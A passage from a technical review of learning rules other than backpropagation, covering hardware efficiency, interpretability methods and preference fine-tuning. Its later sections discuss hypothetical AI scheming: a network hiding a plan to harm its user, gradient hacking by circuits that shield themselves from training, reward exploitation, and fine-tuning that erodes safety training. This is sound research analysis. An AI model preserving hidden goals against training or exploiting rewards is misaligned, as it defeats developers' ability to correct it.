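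Rules that update layers in parallel can finish sooner for the same number of operations, but only if the hardware would otherwise be idle. Hardware can be idle when a model is too big for one GPU and engineers split its layers across a sequence of GPUs, called a pipeline. With backpropagation, the first of four GPUs must keep the activations for about four small batches until their errors come back. SOLO lets that GPU update its layers and discard each batch's activations almost immediately. Yin and colleagues used the freed memory for larger batches and processed up to 1.44 times as many tokens per second as the best backpropagation pipeline with the same division into stages.

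Without a pipeline, the method mostly traded speed for lower memory use. At 1.3 billion parameters, using two modules cut memory per GPU from 48.9 GB to 32.7 GB at about the same speed, while using four cut it to 20.9 GB but ran 17% slower. Backpropagation can make a similar trade through activation checkpointing, in which the network stores only some activations and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. This raises the count above from 6 to at most about 8.

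For networks that settle, the memory saving is doubtful. *Backpropagation-Free Continual Learning* (2026), a review that has not been peer-reviewed, states that their memory use depends on the network's width, not its depth, because they store states instead of a record of the forward pass. But each layer settles in response to its neighbours, so the computer must hold the current state of every layer at once, just as backpropagation must store every layer's activations.

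### Analogue and neuromorphic chips

Each component of a physical circuit holds its own state, which removes this memory requirement, and the circuit settles by itself instead of through a series of matrix multiplications. On conventional hardware, moving data between memory and processor uses more energy than the arithmetic. Perin and colleagues suggest that local rules could save energy where communication is the bottleneck, if suitable hardware exists.

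Neuromorphic chips, which imitate some features of the brain, keep memory next to the processing units and communicate through spikes. Intel's Loihi chip beat conventional solvers by a factor of more than 1,000 in combined energy and time on sparse coding, the problem of finding a few components that together reproduce a signal. In that test, the chip was solving a fixed problem, not training a deep network. According to Al Mubasher and Awad, engineers usually train large spiking networks on GPUs with a version of backpropagation and then move them to the chip. Chips that can learn, including Loihi, support only local plasticity rules.

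The savings claimed for training are mostly estimates. *Backpropagation-Free Continual Learning* cites a projection that a spiking form of equilibrium propagation could use several orders of magnitude less energy than a GPU, but says that the energy figures for such hardware have been projected rather than measured.

### Explanations for the gap

Some alternatives may be less accurate than backpropagation because their gradients are poorer. The best evidence comes from Akrout and colleagues, who changed the feedback in ResNet-50 and kept the network the same. Fixed random feedback hardly worked, feedback that matched the signs of the forward weights did much better, and the weight mirror nearly equalled backpropagation. This explanation does not fit forward-forward or SoftHebb, whose layers have their own objectives.

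Architecture clearly matters for some rules, since convolutional layers are hard to align with random feedback and shortcut connections cause trouble for predictive coding. But the use of architectures tuned for backpropagation cannot fully explain why the alternatives are less accurate. Target propagation did worst in tests by Bartunov and colleagues, even though they chose their smaller architectures to suit it, used the activation function that worked best with it, and removed pooling from the ImageNet network because pooling worked badly with it.

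Spiking networks provide another check, since researchers did not design spiking neurons for backpropagation. QKFormer, a spiking transformer, reached 85.65% on ImageNet when trained by backpropagation with a smooth function in place of the spike's slope. The survey's example of a spiking network trained by spike-timing-dependent plasticity reached 95% on MNIST. Spiking neurons are evidently not what limits the second network's accuracy, although the comparison is rough because the two networks differ in size and design.

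Sara Hooker's phrase "the hardware lottery" describes how a research idea can succeed because it suits the available machines. GPUs are very good at the large matrix multiplications that backpropagation needs. This explains why settling is slow, which leaves researchers time to try fewer settings, but it does not explain why a rule learns less from the same data. In the tests by Filipovich and colleagues, direct feedback alignment would have stayed behind backpropagation even if the backward pass had taken no compute.

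Backpropagation has had more work put into it than the alternatives, so it is hard to tell how much of its advantage comes from the method itself. Several alternatives have improved quickly with modest effort. Forward-forward, for example, went from about 59% to 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in under four years. However, unequal effort is less of a concern in two studies. Bartunov and colleagues gave each method the same search over 60 random settings on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and Filipovich and colleagues set up their tests to favour direct feedback alignment.

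Past work on backpropagation also helps some rules more than others. Kerjan and colleagues first tuned the settings that backpropagation and equilibrium propagation share, such as the learning rate and initial weights, and then the few that equilibrium propagation adds. This was possible because the two methods' gradients nearly agree. Starting the output weights at a fifth of their usual size improved both methods on small ImageNet images. Past work helps forward-forward and Hebbian rules much less, because a loss or learning rate that works for backpropagation may not suit a layer with a different objective. Lack of research effort is therefore a more plausible explanation for their lower accuracy than for that of feedback alignment, which still fails on ImageNet even though it can use nearly everything developed for backpropagation.

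## Interpretability methods under a different learning rule

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network computes internally. They developed nearly all of their methods on networks trained by backpropagation, but most of these methods would also work on networks trained in other ways. Some only read a network's activations and others take derivatives of the finished network, neither of which depends on how the weights got their values. The learning rule matters directly only for methods that assume training minimised a known loss.

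### Reading activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from one layer's activations. If it succeeds, the layer contains that information.

A sparse autoencoder looks for the features that make up a layer's activations h. It computes a list of feature strengths z, and then rebuilds h from them:

z = φ(W_enc h + b)

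ĥ = W_dec z + c

A sparse autoencoder's training loss is ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|z_k|. The second term pushes most feature strengths z_k to zero. This is useful because single units often respond to several unrelated concepts. For example, two units can represent three features as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If the features rarely occur together, a sparse autoencoder can recover all three, although neither unit corresponds to only one of them.

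*On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) explains that the autoencoder trains on activations from a model that has already finished training. The autoencoder's loss has no term for how that model learned. In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) applied the same technique to the language model GPT-2 Small and to electrical recordings of brain activity. The method can therefore run on data from a system whose learning rule is unknown, but this doesn't show that the features it finds there are meaningful.

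Activation patching tests what an activation causes. In the toy network with w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 2, an input of 1 gives h = 0.5 and an output of 1, while an input of 3 gives h = 1.5 and an output of 3. Running the network on 1 but replacing h with 1.5 changes the output to 3, so h accounts for the whole difference in output between the two inputs. The method requires being able to set activations as well as read them.

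### Taking derivatives

Patching a million units one at a time takes a million runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the slopes of the output y:

effect ≈ (h′ − h) ∂y/∂h

In the toy network this gives (1.5 − 0.5) × 2 = 2, which is exact because the network is linear. If the output were h² and h changed from 1 to 3, the estimate would be 4 and the true effect 8. Integrated gradients reduces this problem by averaging the slope along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

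attribution_i = (x_i − x′_i) × average of ∂y/∂x_i along the line

For h², the average slope between 1 and 3 is 4, and multiplying that by the change of 2 in h gives the correct answer of 8. With several inputs, the attributions add up to the total change in the output.

These methods use the same backward calculation as backpropagation but leave the weights fixed. Standard software can do this calculation for any network whose forward pass it can differentiate. Even if the network was trained with feedback alignment, the software calculates the true slopes without using the feedback weights B. Slopes calculated with B could be badly wrong. In the toy network, for example, b = −1 would give the hidden unit's effect the wrong sign.

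A learning rule that needs no derivatives can train networks that are not differentiable. *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025), a study of training behaviour with the same main title as Hinton's paper, notes that forward-forward networks can include black-box components whose derivatives are unknown. Derivatives cannot pass through such a component, but activation patching still works on either side of it.

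### Assuming a known loss

Influence functions estimate how the trained weights would differ if one training example had counted slightly more. Suppose training has minimised the average loss L, so that its gradient is zero. Giving example j a little extra weight ε moves the minimum, and the gradient must be zero at the new minimum too. Therefore

H dθ/dε + ∇L_j = 0

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L_j

where θ is the list of all the weights, ∇L_j is the gradient of example j's loss, and H contains the second derivatives of the average loss. Multiplying this change by the gradient of the loss on a test example shows how much the training example affected that prediction.

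For example, suppose a single weight w minimises the average of ½(w − t)² for targets of 1, 2 and 6. The weight ends at 3, where H is 1 and the gradient for the target of 6 is −3, so the formula predicts a change of 3ε. Removing that target corresponds to ε = −1/3, which gives an estimate of 2 for the new weight. The true value is 1.5, and the estimate is off because removing one of three examples is a large change.

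The derivation of influence functions assumes that the gradient of the loss is zero at the trained weights. This is only roughly true even under backpropagation, since engineers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and it is not true at all under some other rules. For example, SoftHebb trains its hidden layers without labels, but an influence function based on the classification loss would typically predict that changing a training image's label would have changed the hidden weights.

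One way to repair the method is to replace the gradient with the rule's own average update, u(θ). If training stops where this update is zero, the same argument gives

dθ/dε = −J⁻¹ u_j

where J contains the derivatives of u with respect to the weights. For gradient descent, u is −∇L and the formula reduces to the original one. The calculation then requires a known rule and a stable end point instead of a known loss. It is also harder to do at scale, because J is generally not symmetric, and common shortcuts for working with H rely on its symmetry.

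Studies of training dynamics can be adapted in a similar way. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *The Influence of Learning Rule on Representation Dynamics in Wide Neural Networks*, describe learning through a table K, whose entries give the effect of training on one example on the output for another. For several different rules, the output for example μ changes at the rate

df_μ/dt = Σ_ν Δ_ν K_μν

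where Δ_ν is the error signal for example ν. Each layer adds to K the product of two overlaps. One measures how similar the layer's activations are for the two examples, and the other measures how well the rule's error signal for one example matches the true gradient for the other. Changing the learning rule changes only the error signal in this formula, but it can greatly change how K develops.

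### What changes for each family

A trained predictive-coding network needs only a forward pass to produce its output, so probes, patching and derivatives apply without modification. Influence functions, however, depend on how training nudged or clamped the output. With weak nudging, training follows the gradient of a stated loss. With partial clamping, as Kerjan and colleagues point out, the updates generally do not minimise any objective, even when the clamping is very weak. Ordinary predictive coding clamps the output fully and minimises the settled energy, so an influence function should use that energy.

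When a network has feedback connections, a researcher who patches a hidden unit has to hold it at the new value while the rest of the network settles. Suppose the toy network's output feeds back to its hidden unit with a strength of 0.2. For an input of 1, it settles at h ≈ 0.83 and y ≈ 1.67. If the researcher sets h to 1.5 and then releases it, h returns to 0.83. Holding h at 1.5 gives an output of 3. In deeper networks, holding one layer also changes the layers below it, so patching no longer isolates the path forward from that layer.

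Derivatives also have to include the feedback. The slope of the settled output with respect to the input is about 1.67, compared with 1 for the forward connections alone. Automatic differentiation through the settling steps can give the correct value, as long as the network has settled.

**Forward-forward layers.** Hinton's classifier adds up the goodness of its layers for each possible label, so each layer's contribution to a decision is easy to read. If two layers give the label 3 goodness values of 7 and 5, and give the label 8 values of 4 and 7, the network outputs 3 because its total is 12 against 11. The first layer's goodness is higher for 3, and the second layer's is higher for 8. Software can still differentiate the total goodness through all the layers.

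Wu and colleagues note that the combined update is not the gradient of any overall objective, so an influence function has no single loss to use. In the original algorithm, however, each layer's update depends only on its own weights and those below it, so the repaired formula can be applied one layer at a time, from the bottom up.

According to *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025), forward-forward in effect fits a sequence of networks with one hidden layer each. The lower layers are not trained to compute features useful to the higher ones. Circuit analysis, which traces how features in one layer combine to form features in the next, might therefore find less coordination between layers than in a network trained end to end.

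A spiking neuron with a threshold of 1 stays silent when its input is 0.9 and fires when it is 1.1. The slope of its output is zero at both values, so methods based on derivatives show no effect, while patching the input from one value to the other shows a large one. Replacing the threshold with a smooth curve gives a useful slope, but for a slightly different neuron. Probes and sparse autoencoders can use the number of spikes in a short period, but this ignores their exact timing. These problems come from the spiking neurons and are the same when the network is trained with backpropagation.

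### Do different rules learn different features?

Even if an interpretability method still runs, its usual findings might not hold in a network with different internal features. These features are more likely to differ under biased rules and rules with their own objectives than under rules that reproduce backpropagation's gradient.

*Emergent Representations in Networks Trained with the Forward-Forward Algorithm* (Tosato et al., 2025) reports that small groups of units in these networks became active for particular categories while most units stayed silent. Standard backpropagation does not usually produce this pattern, but it can emerge when backpropagation trains a network on forward-forward's goodness objective. The sparsity therefore seems to depend more on the objective than on the absence of a backward pass.

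*A theory for the sparsity emerged in the Forward Forward algorithm* (2023) examined how sparsity emerges in a single layer of 2,000 units trained on MNIST. After most updates, activations were sparser for more than half the examples in a batch, whether the examples were positive or negative. The paper's theoretical condition did not fully match the examples whose activations became sparser. Naturally sparse layers might be easier to interpret, since sparse autoencoders impose sparsity to aid interpretation, but a unit that is rarely active can still respond to several concepts. The deeper layers of a forward-forward network may also come to respond similarly to every input.

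Bordelon and Pehlevan's theory covers feedback alignment, direct feedback alignment and a Hebbian rule weighted by the output error in extremely wide networks. The results depend on how much the features change during training. In the "lazy" limit they do not change, and feedback alignment with feedback weights uncorrelated with the forward weights is equivalent to training only the last layer. If the initial correlation is 0.5, features three layers below the last hidden layer contribute an eighth as much as they do under backpropagation.

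In the "rich" regime, where features move, the order can be surprising. For a two-layer linear network, Bordelon and Pehlevan derived exact formulas for how strongly the hidden layer ends up representing the target. The strength starts at 1 and depends on the size of the target multiplied by a richness setting:

| Rule | Richness × target = 2 | Richness × target = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 2.24 | 10.05 |
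| Feedback alignment, unrelated feedback | 2.39 | 7.10 |
| Feedback alignment, feedback initially equal to forward weights | 1.72 | 5.97 |

Feedback alignment changes the hidden features more when its feedback starts out worse, because the forward weights have to move further. It is slightly above backpropagation in the first column and well below it in the second. The error-weighted Hebbian rule makes the hidden activations larger but hardly aligns them with the task, so most of the useful learning happens in the last layer. These results come from fully connected networks and very small datasets, and the theory does not yet cover how well the different features generalise.

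*Characterizing emergent representations in a space of candidate learning rules* (Cao, Summerfield and Saxe, 2020) studies a family of rules that includes gradient descent, contrastive Hebbian learning and predictive coding. Many of these rules reached zero training error, but only some adjusted the intermediate layers toward the task. Perfect training accuracy is therefore weak evidence that two networks work the same way inside.

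### Sharper minima in recurrent networks

*Beyond accuracy* (Liu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) compared rules for training recurrent networks. The biologically plausible rules generalised worse, and less consistently, than rules that followed the gradient more closely. They also tended to end in sharper minima, where a small change to the weights raises the loss a lot.

A rule that follows an incomplete gradient can settle where the curvature is too high for gradient descent. For a single weight w with loss kw²/2, where k is the curvature, gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηk at each step, so it can settle only if k is below 2/η. With η = 0.1, that limit is 20. For a rule whose updates are a quarter as long, the limit is 80. In this simple case, making that rule's learning rate four times higher would remove the difference.

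The sharper minima show that the rules reach different weights, but the networks could still have similar features. *Can Biologically Plausible Temporal Credit Assignment Rules Match BPTT for Neural Similarity?* (Liu, Yang and Cueva, 2025) compared the networks' activity with brain recordings. At equal task accuracy, networks trained with e-prop matched the recordings about as closely as networks trained by backpropagation through time, and the two kinds of network had similar dynamics. The architecture and starting weights could affect the similarity to brain activity more than the learning rule did.

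### A withdrawn result on visual cortex

Leutenegger (2026), in *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment*, trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with different learning rules and compared their responses with brain scans of three people looking at 720 photographs. The study used representational similarity analysis, which ranks pairs of images by how differently a system responds to them, then correlates the network's ranking with the brain's. Similarity to V1, the first cortical area to process visual input, fell during training. It appeared to fall about twice as much under backpropagation as under predictive coding or spike-timing-dependent plasticity.

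In August 2026, Leutenegger withdrew the claim about local rules because of a software error. During testing, the networks trained by those two rules had rescaled each batch of images using the batch's own statistics, whereas the other networks used stored ones. With the error fixed, the correlation fell by 0.040 for predictive coding, 0.031 for backpropagation and 0.018 for spike-timing-dependent plasticity. Even the corrected figure is weak evidence about predictive coding, because the first layer's weights had changed by only about 2% and the third layer's had not changed at all.

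The related study *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) found no significant differences between trained networks in an area that responds to objects, or between any two networks in a still higher area. For the higher area, however, the study used a layer trained by backpropagation even in the predictive-coding and spike-timing networks. Accuracy also ranged from 38.8% for feedback alignment to 75.0% for backpropagation, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the rule from the effect of learning the task well.

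*Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026) found that the apparent advantage of untrained networks also depended on how the analysis normalised the brain responses. When the analysis instead predicted each brain response from the network's features, the network trained by backpropagation did better than the untrained one in both datasets. A simple model using only brightness and contrast did better still. Similarity to V1 is therefore a poor guide to whether learning rules produce different features.

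### No sparse-autoencoder or circuit studies

Nobody appears to have published a sparse-autoencoder or circuit study of a network trained without backpropagation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) presents findings from language, images and robot control as evidence that networks generally represent more features than they have units, and that sparse autoencoders can separate those features. That evidence covers different kinds of data more than different learning rules.

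Some learning rules may well be exceptions. Under Sanger's rule, for example, units learn components at right angles to one another, so the layer has no more directions than units, although each component may still mix several concepts. The 2-billion-parameter SOLO model is convenient for testing this because it has a backpropagation counterpart trained on the same data. Researchers could train sparse autoencoders on both models and compare their features on either side of the point where SOLO blocks the gradient.

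### Mortal computation

A digital model's weights can be stored in a file and give the same results on any suitable computer. Hinton proposed giving up this portability to save energy in his 2022 forward-forward paper, and called the approach mortal computation. The network learns on analogue hardware whose components all differ slightly. Its weights compensate for the differences in that particular device, so the learned knowledge is lost when the device fails.

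If a task needs a connection of strength 2, and a component on one device passes 10% more current than its setting indicates, the device learns a setting of about 1.82. The same setting produces a strength of about 1.64 on a device whose component passes 10% less current than indicated. Such errors across billions of connections could ruin the copied network. The designer may also be unable to measure every setting or activation inside the device.

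These limits come from the hardware, not the learning rule. A forward-forward network simulated on a GPU is as easy to copy and inspect as any other. Intel's Loihi chip learns by local rules, but it is digital, so its weights can in principle be copied. If engineers trained a network by backpropagation and then adjusted it to one analogue device, the adjusted weights would be tied to that device. The learning rule matters indirectly, because backpropagation needs an accurate model of the forward pass, which is not available for such a device. Better local rules could therefore make this hardware more practical.

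| Method | Effect of hardware that cannot be copied or fully read |
|---|---|
| Probes and sparse autoencoders | Limited to activations that sensors can record |
| Activation patching | Limited to points where an outside signal can set the activation |
| Integrated gradients and attribution patching | No exact derivatives from software |
| Influence functions | Lost, because they need gradients and curvature for all the weights |
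| Tracing circuits through the weights | Lost wherever the weights are unreadable |

Losing the ability to copy a model would also slow the remaining methods. Researchers can run thousands of altered copies of a digital model at once and restore the original afterwards. With a single device, they would have to run experiments one after another while its components slowly drifted.

Some derivatives could come from the device itself. In the proof behind equilibrium propagation, an input can take the place of a weight, which gives

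dL/dx = lim (β → 0) of (1/β)(∂F/∂x nudged − ∂F/∂x free)

In a resistor network, the slope of the energy with respect to an input voltage is the current flowing in at that input. Comparing the input currents with and without a weak nudge would therefore show how much each input affects the loss, without reading any internal weights. Integrated gradients would require repeating this measurement at several points between the baseline and the actual input.

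Hinton suggests preserving what such a network has learned through distillation, which trains a second network to reproduce the outputs of the first. If the second network is digital, researchers can apply every interpretability method to it. But two networks can produce the same outputs through different internal steps, so an explanation of the copy may be wrong about the original.

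## Alignment training under a different learning rule

Most interpretability methods examine a network after training. Alignment training changes the network, so it depends more directly on how an error at the output reaches the weights. For language models, much of this work is preference fine-tuning, in which people or other models compare pairs of responses and training makes the preferred kind more likely.

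### From a preference to a change in every weight

*One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) describes the three stages of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune the model on good example responses. They then train a reward model to predict which of two responses people will prefer. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model to earn high rewards while staying close to the fine-tuned version.

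Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. If people prefer response A to response B, its loss is

L = −log σ(m)

m = c [log π(A)/π₀(A) − log π(B)/π₀(B)]

Here π is the probability the model gives to a response, π₀ is the probability it gave before preference training, σ is the logistic function and c is a constant. The margin m measures how far training has shifted the model from B toward A.

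At the start, m is zero. With c = 0.1, the slope of the loss is −0.05 for the log-probability of A and +0.05 for that of B. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the slope for each token's log-probability in A is also −0.05. If the model gave one of these tokens a probability of 0.2 and an alternative a probability of 0.3, the slope is −0.04 for that token's score (the raw output that the model turns into a probability) and +0.015 for the alternative's. These slopes make up the output error e, which backpropagation turns into a slope for every weight. The human judgement affects the weights only through e, so another learning rule could start from the same error and distribute it across the weights differently.

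Preference training may not need to change every layer equally. In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) copied activations between a base model and its preference-tuned version and found that the middle layers largely determined the tuned behaviour. If that is typical, a rule's gradient cosine in the middle layers matters more than its average across all layers. However, the result comes from one model with about a billion parameters.

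### What each family could use

The families differ in what they could take from a preference:

| Family | Usable signal | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback alignment and learned feedback weights | Output error e | Simulated robots trained with rewards |
| Equilibrium propagation and weakly nudged predictive coding | Nudge from the preference loss | Image classification |
| Forward-forward | Preferred response as positive, rejected response as negative | Language models trained to reject random tokens |
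| Three-factor rules | One reward for the whole response | Image classification with rewards |
| Weight perturbation | Loss or reward of altered copies | Fine-tuning of large language models |

Rules that approximate the gradient work with any differentiable loss on the output. DPO's loss is harder to use in a network that settles, because it depends on two responses at once. The network could process both responses without a nudge to find m, then process each again with a nudge proportional to c(1 − σ(m)) that makes A more likely and B less likely. Full clamping fits less well because it needs a target output, and a rejected response provides only an output to move away from.

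Forward-forward suits preference data in one respect, since every rejected response can serve as a negative example. Each layer could learn to give A more goodness than B. But goodness scores a complete response, while a language model must assign a probability to each possible next token. A forward-forward network might therefore work better as a reward model than as the model that generates text. Nobody seems to have tried this, and the layers would also need some replacement for π₀, which stops DPO from rewarding unlimited change.

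Alignment training is hardest with a plain three-factor rule, because a reward broadcast to every weight cannot assign credit precisely. RLHF also gives a single reward for a whole response, but backpropagation combines that reward with each weight's effect on the response. In reinforcement-learning experiments by Yamada and colleagues, error diffusion avoided the problem because the training objective supplied an error for each output.

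### Fine-tuning language models by perturbation

Most of the direct evidence comes from random perturbation, which needs only forward passes. Huang and Galatolo (2026), in *Contrastive Activation-Guided Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation for Memory-Efficient LLM Alignment*, used it to minimise DPO's loss on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The basic method, MeZO, measures the loss after adding a small random change to the original weights and again after subtracting the same change from them, then uses the difference to estimate the slope in that direction.

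Huang and Galatolo's own method uses each layer's inputs to choose the directions of its random changes. The gradient for a layer is δxᵀ, so each row is a combination of the layer's inputs, and random changes in other directions only add noise. The method records each layer's inputs for the preferred and rejected responses, subtracts one set from the other, and makes random changes only along the main directions of the difference. With four directions, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs 4,000 random numbers instead of a million.

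A larger language model compared the trained models' responses to 500 prompts:

| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeZO against the starting model | 25.8% | 36.8% | 37.4% |
| Guided perturbation against the starting model | 34.6% | 36.8% | 28.6% |
| Backpropagation against the starting model | 26.6% | 55.0% | 18.4% |
| Guided perturbation against backpropagation | 34.2% | 32.8% | 33.0% |

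Unguided perturbation made the model worse, while the guided version did about as well as backpropagation. It is less clear whether subtracting the two sets of activations helped. A version that used both sets without subtracting lost to the full method, 31.8% to 35.4%, but chance could easily produce that gap with 500 prompts. Peak memory was 11.08 GB on sequences of 2,048 tokens, compared with 26.94 GB for backpropagation.

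*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses perturbation to address a weakness in DPO's loss, which depends only on the margin between the preferred and rejected responses and so can fall while both become less likely. If the log-probability of the preferred response drops by 1 and that of the rejected response by 3, the margin grows, and the lost probability goes to other responses. Chen and colleagues cite a case where DPO made a model comply with a harmful request it had previously refused, because probability moved away from refusals in general.

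They therefore treated pairs with similar responses separately. Their method randomly changes the output layer, checks whether the preferred response became more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combines many of these yes-or-no results into an update. They report improvements on several families of models. The results show that some failures of preference training come from the loss and would remain under a better learning rule. Because ordinary DPO still handles the clearer pairs, the results don't establish that perturbation could replace backpropagation.

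Evolution strategies can also use rewards directly. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu, Gan and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters on an arithmetic puzzle, using 30 altered copies of the model per update. The largest model's accuracy rose from 8.1% to 61.2%, compared with 51.3% for the best reinforcement-learning run. For a model of this size, the variance formula for weight perturbation gives a typical cosine similarity of only about 0.00006 between the update and the true gradient. The method may work because fine-tuning depends on few directions in weight space. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) cites evidence that the loss curves strongly in only a small number of directions.

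Perturbation also works when the goal has no derivative. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used evolution strategies to train for a relation between a model's answer to a question and what the model says about its own knowledge in a separate prompt. Reinforcement learning with backpropagation does not need a differentiable reward either.

In all these experiments, the model had already learned language through backpropagation, so the results are evidence about the last stage of training, not about building an aligned model without backpropagation from the start.

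### Does following the gradient help alignment?

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control* that gradient descent gives developers much more control over AI than anyone has over a person. If an AI secretly planned to kill its user, they wrote, gradient descent would make this less likely because the circuitry behind the plan "can be dismantled and reconfigured into circuits that directly improve performance". In their argument, nobody needs to find or understand that circuitry. Steven Byrnes quotes this passage in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023) and disputes that it would apply to AI built more like a brain.

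Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) makes the case in more detail. Gradient hacking is a hypothetical process in which part of a network influences training so as to preserve itself. Backpropagation computes how every weight affects the loss and changes all the weights at once. If a circuit raises the loss, training weakens the circuit, its inputs, its outputs and the parts of the network that respond to it. The circuit cannot shield itself as long as a differentiable path connects it to the loss. The essay also describes failed attempts to construct small gradient hackers by hand, which are some evidence that gradient hackers are hard to build but not that they are impossible.

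Both arguments apply only to circuits that affect the training loss. If a plan would activate only in situations absent from training, changing it would not change the loss, so gradient descent gets no signal to remove it. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* raises the related objection that training might produce an AI that pursues something merely correlated with the intended target.

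Suppose a reward model has two inputs, x1 for whether an answer is true and x2 for whether it pleases the user, and scores answers as w1 x1 + w2 x2. In training, the inputs are either both 1, with a correct score of 1, or both 0, with a correct score of 0. Any weights that add up to 1 therefore give zero loss. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent ends with each at 0.5. The trained model gives a pleasing falsehood a score of 0.5, although it scores every training example correctly.

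### What an approximate gradient changes

Let g be the gradient and let the weights move a small distance s. If the gradient cosine is κ, the loss changes by

ΔL ≈ −s‖g‖κ

A cosine of 0.3 between a rule's update and the gradient step gives 30% of the best possible loss reduction for a step of that length. The component at right angles to the gradient is √(1 − 0.3²), or about 95%, of the step's length. To reduce the loss as much as a gradient step does, the rule has to move the weights 3.3 times as far, and the objective doesn't determine most of that movement.

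A learning rule that only roughly follows the gradient weakens the claim that training corrects every harmful part of the network. Suppose the loss has slopes of 3 and 1 with respect to two weights. Gradient descent lowers both weights, in the proportion 3 to 1. A rule that lowers the first by 3 and raises the second by 1 still has a cosine of 0.8 with the gradient descent update, so the loss falls although the second weight moves the wrong way. If the second weight supports an unwanted behaviour that adds little to the loss, the behaviour gets stronger. If the behaviour starts to add a lot to the loss, its slope will eventually dominate and the loss will rise, which makes the problem noticeable. The concern is therefore mainly about behaviours whose effect on the loss stays small.

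Conjecture similarly argues that optimisers such as genetic algorithms leave room for a gradient hacker to survive, because they find a direction that lowers the loss but not the steepest one. Ordinary training leaves some room too, since engineers cap large gradients and average over batches of examples, so backpropagation and an approximate rule differ in degree.

The effect of the extra movement also depends on whether it is random or systematic. If each update has a cosine of 0.3 with the true gradient update and the gradient stays steady, 100 steps of length 1 move the weights 30 units in the right direction. The sideways movement adds up to only about 10 units if its direction is random at each step, but to 95 if its direction is always the same. Perturbation methods have random errors, while fixed random feedback has a persistent bias.

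*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that evolution strategies performed competitively with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, but gradually erased an earlier skill. The weights drifted about 1,000 times as far as under GRPO for the same number of steps. Random movement in directions that hardly affect the new task may still damage performance on an old one. Safety training could be lost in the same way, but this is conjecture, since the study followed a single earlier skill and did not test safety.

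The cosine formula compares steps from the same weights, so it does not rank differently trained networks. In an experiment by Hao and colleagues, one method had a cosine of 0.68 in the deep layers, but a small step along its error signals lowered the test loss by only 0.0004, compared with 0.0019 for a method with a cosine of 0.32. The gradient can be longer in one network than in another, and how well a network trains also depends on how successive steps combine.

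Low loss does not determine a network's goals, whether the learning rule is exact or approximate, but the rule may influence which goal the network learns. In the reward-model example, a rule that changed w1 three times as fast as w2 would produce weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the model would score the pleasing falsehood at 0.25 instead of 0.5. If w2 changed three times as fast as w1, the score would be 0.75. The experiments on direct feedback alignment showed that random feedback steers networks toward particular solutions, but there is no known reason why those solutions should be safer or more dangerous.

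Qiu and colleagues claim that when they fine-tuned models to give concise answers, models trained with reinforcement learning tended to exploit the reward unless the researchers added a penalty, while models trained with evolution strategies did not. They suggest that an exploit is less useful under evolution strategies because the reward is averaged over many altered copies of the model, and the exploit has to work in most of them. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on averaging over random changes, so it would not extend to other alternatives to backpropagation.

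### Learning after evaluation

Developers usually evaluate a language model and then deploy it with fixed weights. Local updates that need little computation could make it practical for a model to keep learning on a phone, robot or specialised chip, so its behaviour might change after the evaluation. If every device learned from different experience, testing one would also give developers less information about the others.

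Fine-tuning with backpropagation can already weaken safety training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites findings that this often happens even when the new data is harmless. Updates with a local rule would take fewer resources, but no one seems to have measured whether each update would weaken safety training more or less than one made with backpropagation.

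Byrnes raises the problem for brain-like AI, which would learn continuously. He argues that reading the morning newspaper would change such a system's weights and so call earlier experiments on it into question. Belrose replied in the comments on his post that developers could study this learning by letting the system learn in different environments and observing the results. She added that unstable learning harms capabilities as well as alignment, so pessimists need a reason to think that alignment would suffer more, and without anyone noticing.

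The fine-tuning results provide part of such a reason, because a model can learn a new task while losing some of its safety training. Researchers detected this loss by retesting the models, so the results do not show that it would go unnoticed. Retesting becomes harder as updates become more frequent and more private.

Kaj Sotala objected that a year of detailed observations of a person would not become useless after that person read one newspaper. Byrnes largely agreed, but said the relevant question was whether values can change over years. He expects demand for general-purpose systems that learn unfamiliar jobs as they work, because there are too many combinations of skills to prepare a specialist for each. Whether an evaluation is still valid would then depend on how much the system has learned since, whichever learning rule it uses.

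### Byrnes's view of brain-like systems

The systems Byrnes has in mind use actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which one part chooses actions and another, the critic, predicts future reward. The critic learns from the temporal-difference error. Ignoring any discount for delay, this is

M = r + V′ − V

where r is the reward just received, V is the earlier prediction and V′ is the new one. If the prediction rises from 0.4 to 0.7 and no reward arrives, M is 0.3, so the system reinforces whatever it just did.

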